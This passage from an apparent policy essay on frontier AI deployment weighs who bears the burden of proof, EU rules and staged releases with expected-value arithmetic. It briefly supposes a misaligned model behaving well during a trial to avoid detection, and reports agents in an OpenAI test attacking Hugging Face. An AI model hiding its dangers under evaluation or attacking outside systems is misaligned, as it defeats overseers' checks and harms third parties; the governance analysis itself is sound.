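The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose p in the payoff table could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. If critics have to prove the model is dangerous, the developer can rely on the lower figure and deploy without safeguards. If the developer has to prove the model is safe, it must assume the higher figure and hold back. Choosing who bears the burden therefore has the same effect as choosing which end of a confidence interval to use.

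In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan examined, government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies must show that they meet the standard, and inspectors then check that they still do. Behrens and Özcan found that AI developers mostly govern themselves, under voluntary commitments with loosely defined limits. The European Commission's Code is closer to the other industries' approach, though developers still set their own standard for acceptable risk. Before selling a model, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering its risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

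There are good reasons to put most of the burden of proof on developers. They have the models, the test results and the records of use, and they profit from the deployment, while many of the people it could harm do not. Price's argument about disasters also supports this, and Anthropic's rule-out standard for Claude Opus 4 put the burden on the company.

No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm. AEI points out that people can use and modify language models in too many ways for anyone to list every danger beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and cannot rule out unknown risks. A regulator that demanded proof against every conceivable harm would have to forbid every model or accept arguments that do not prove what they claim to.

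Dividing the burden of proof seems more reasonable. Critics should have to describe a definite harm and a plausible causal path to it. This takes little private information and excludes most claims that a harm is merely possible. The developer should then have to estimate the probability of the harm and show that it is below a stated limit. For the driverless taxis, this would mean publishing mileage as well as crashes. For a new model that might help terrorists, it would mean testing what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

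### Releasing in stages

The payoff table treats deployment as a single choice, but a developer can often release a model to a few people, see what happens and then decide about the rest. Suppose p is 5%, and the developer first offers the model without safeguards to 1% of its users. If the model is harmful, this trial causes a loss of 100, which is 1% of 10,000. Let d be the chance that the trial reveals the danger in time for the developer to withdraw the model. If the trial misses the danger, the developer releases the model to everyone and the total loss is 10,000. Ignoring the cost of delay, the expected value is

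0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × [100d + 10,000(1 − d)] = 495d − 405.

If the trial always reveals the danger, a staged release without safeguards has an expected value of 90, compared with 26 for releasing to everyone at once with safeguards. If the trial reveals the danger only half the time, the expected value falls to about −158, which is worse than holding back. The trial has to catch about 87% of harmful models before a staged release without safeguards beats an immediate release with them. A staged release with safeguards has an expected value of about 51 even if the trial misses half the dangers.

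A staged release therefore works well for harms that appear quickly and often, such as minor crashes or bad answers to common questions. It protects much less against harms that are rare, slow or deliberately hidden. Someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon might need years, and a misaligned model might behave well throughout the trial.

The developer must also be able to stop, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights. The European Commission's Code therefore lists keeping the weights private at first as one way to stage access, as well as starting with vetted users and expanding as evidence comes in. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3.

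Reversibility also affects the case for waiting, because a developer that holds back can usually release the model later, whereas some harms from releasing it are permanent. This favours delay if the developer will learn something useful while waiting, such as the result of a trial already under way. The argument is weaker when no such evidence is coming, or when delay itself does permanent harm, such as when patients the model could have helped die before its release. AEI suggests that governments should prevent a release when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. That point comes soonest for harms whose first occurrence would be both catastrophic and irreversible.

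Holding a model back from the public can still leave some risk, although the table assumes it leaves none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make that decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. For such models, developers need to apply a decision rule before internal testing and use, as well as before release.
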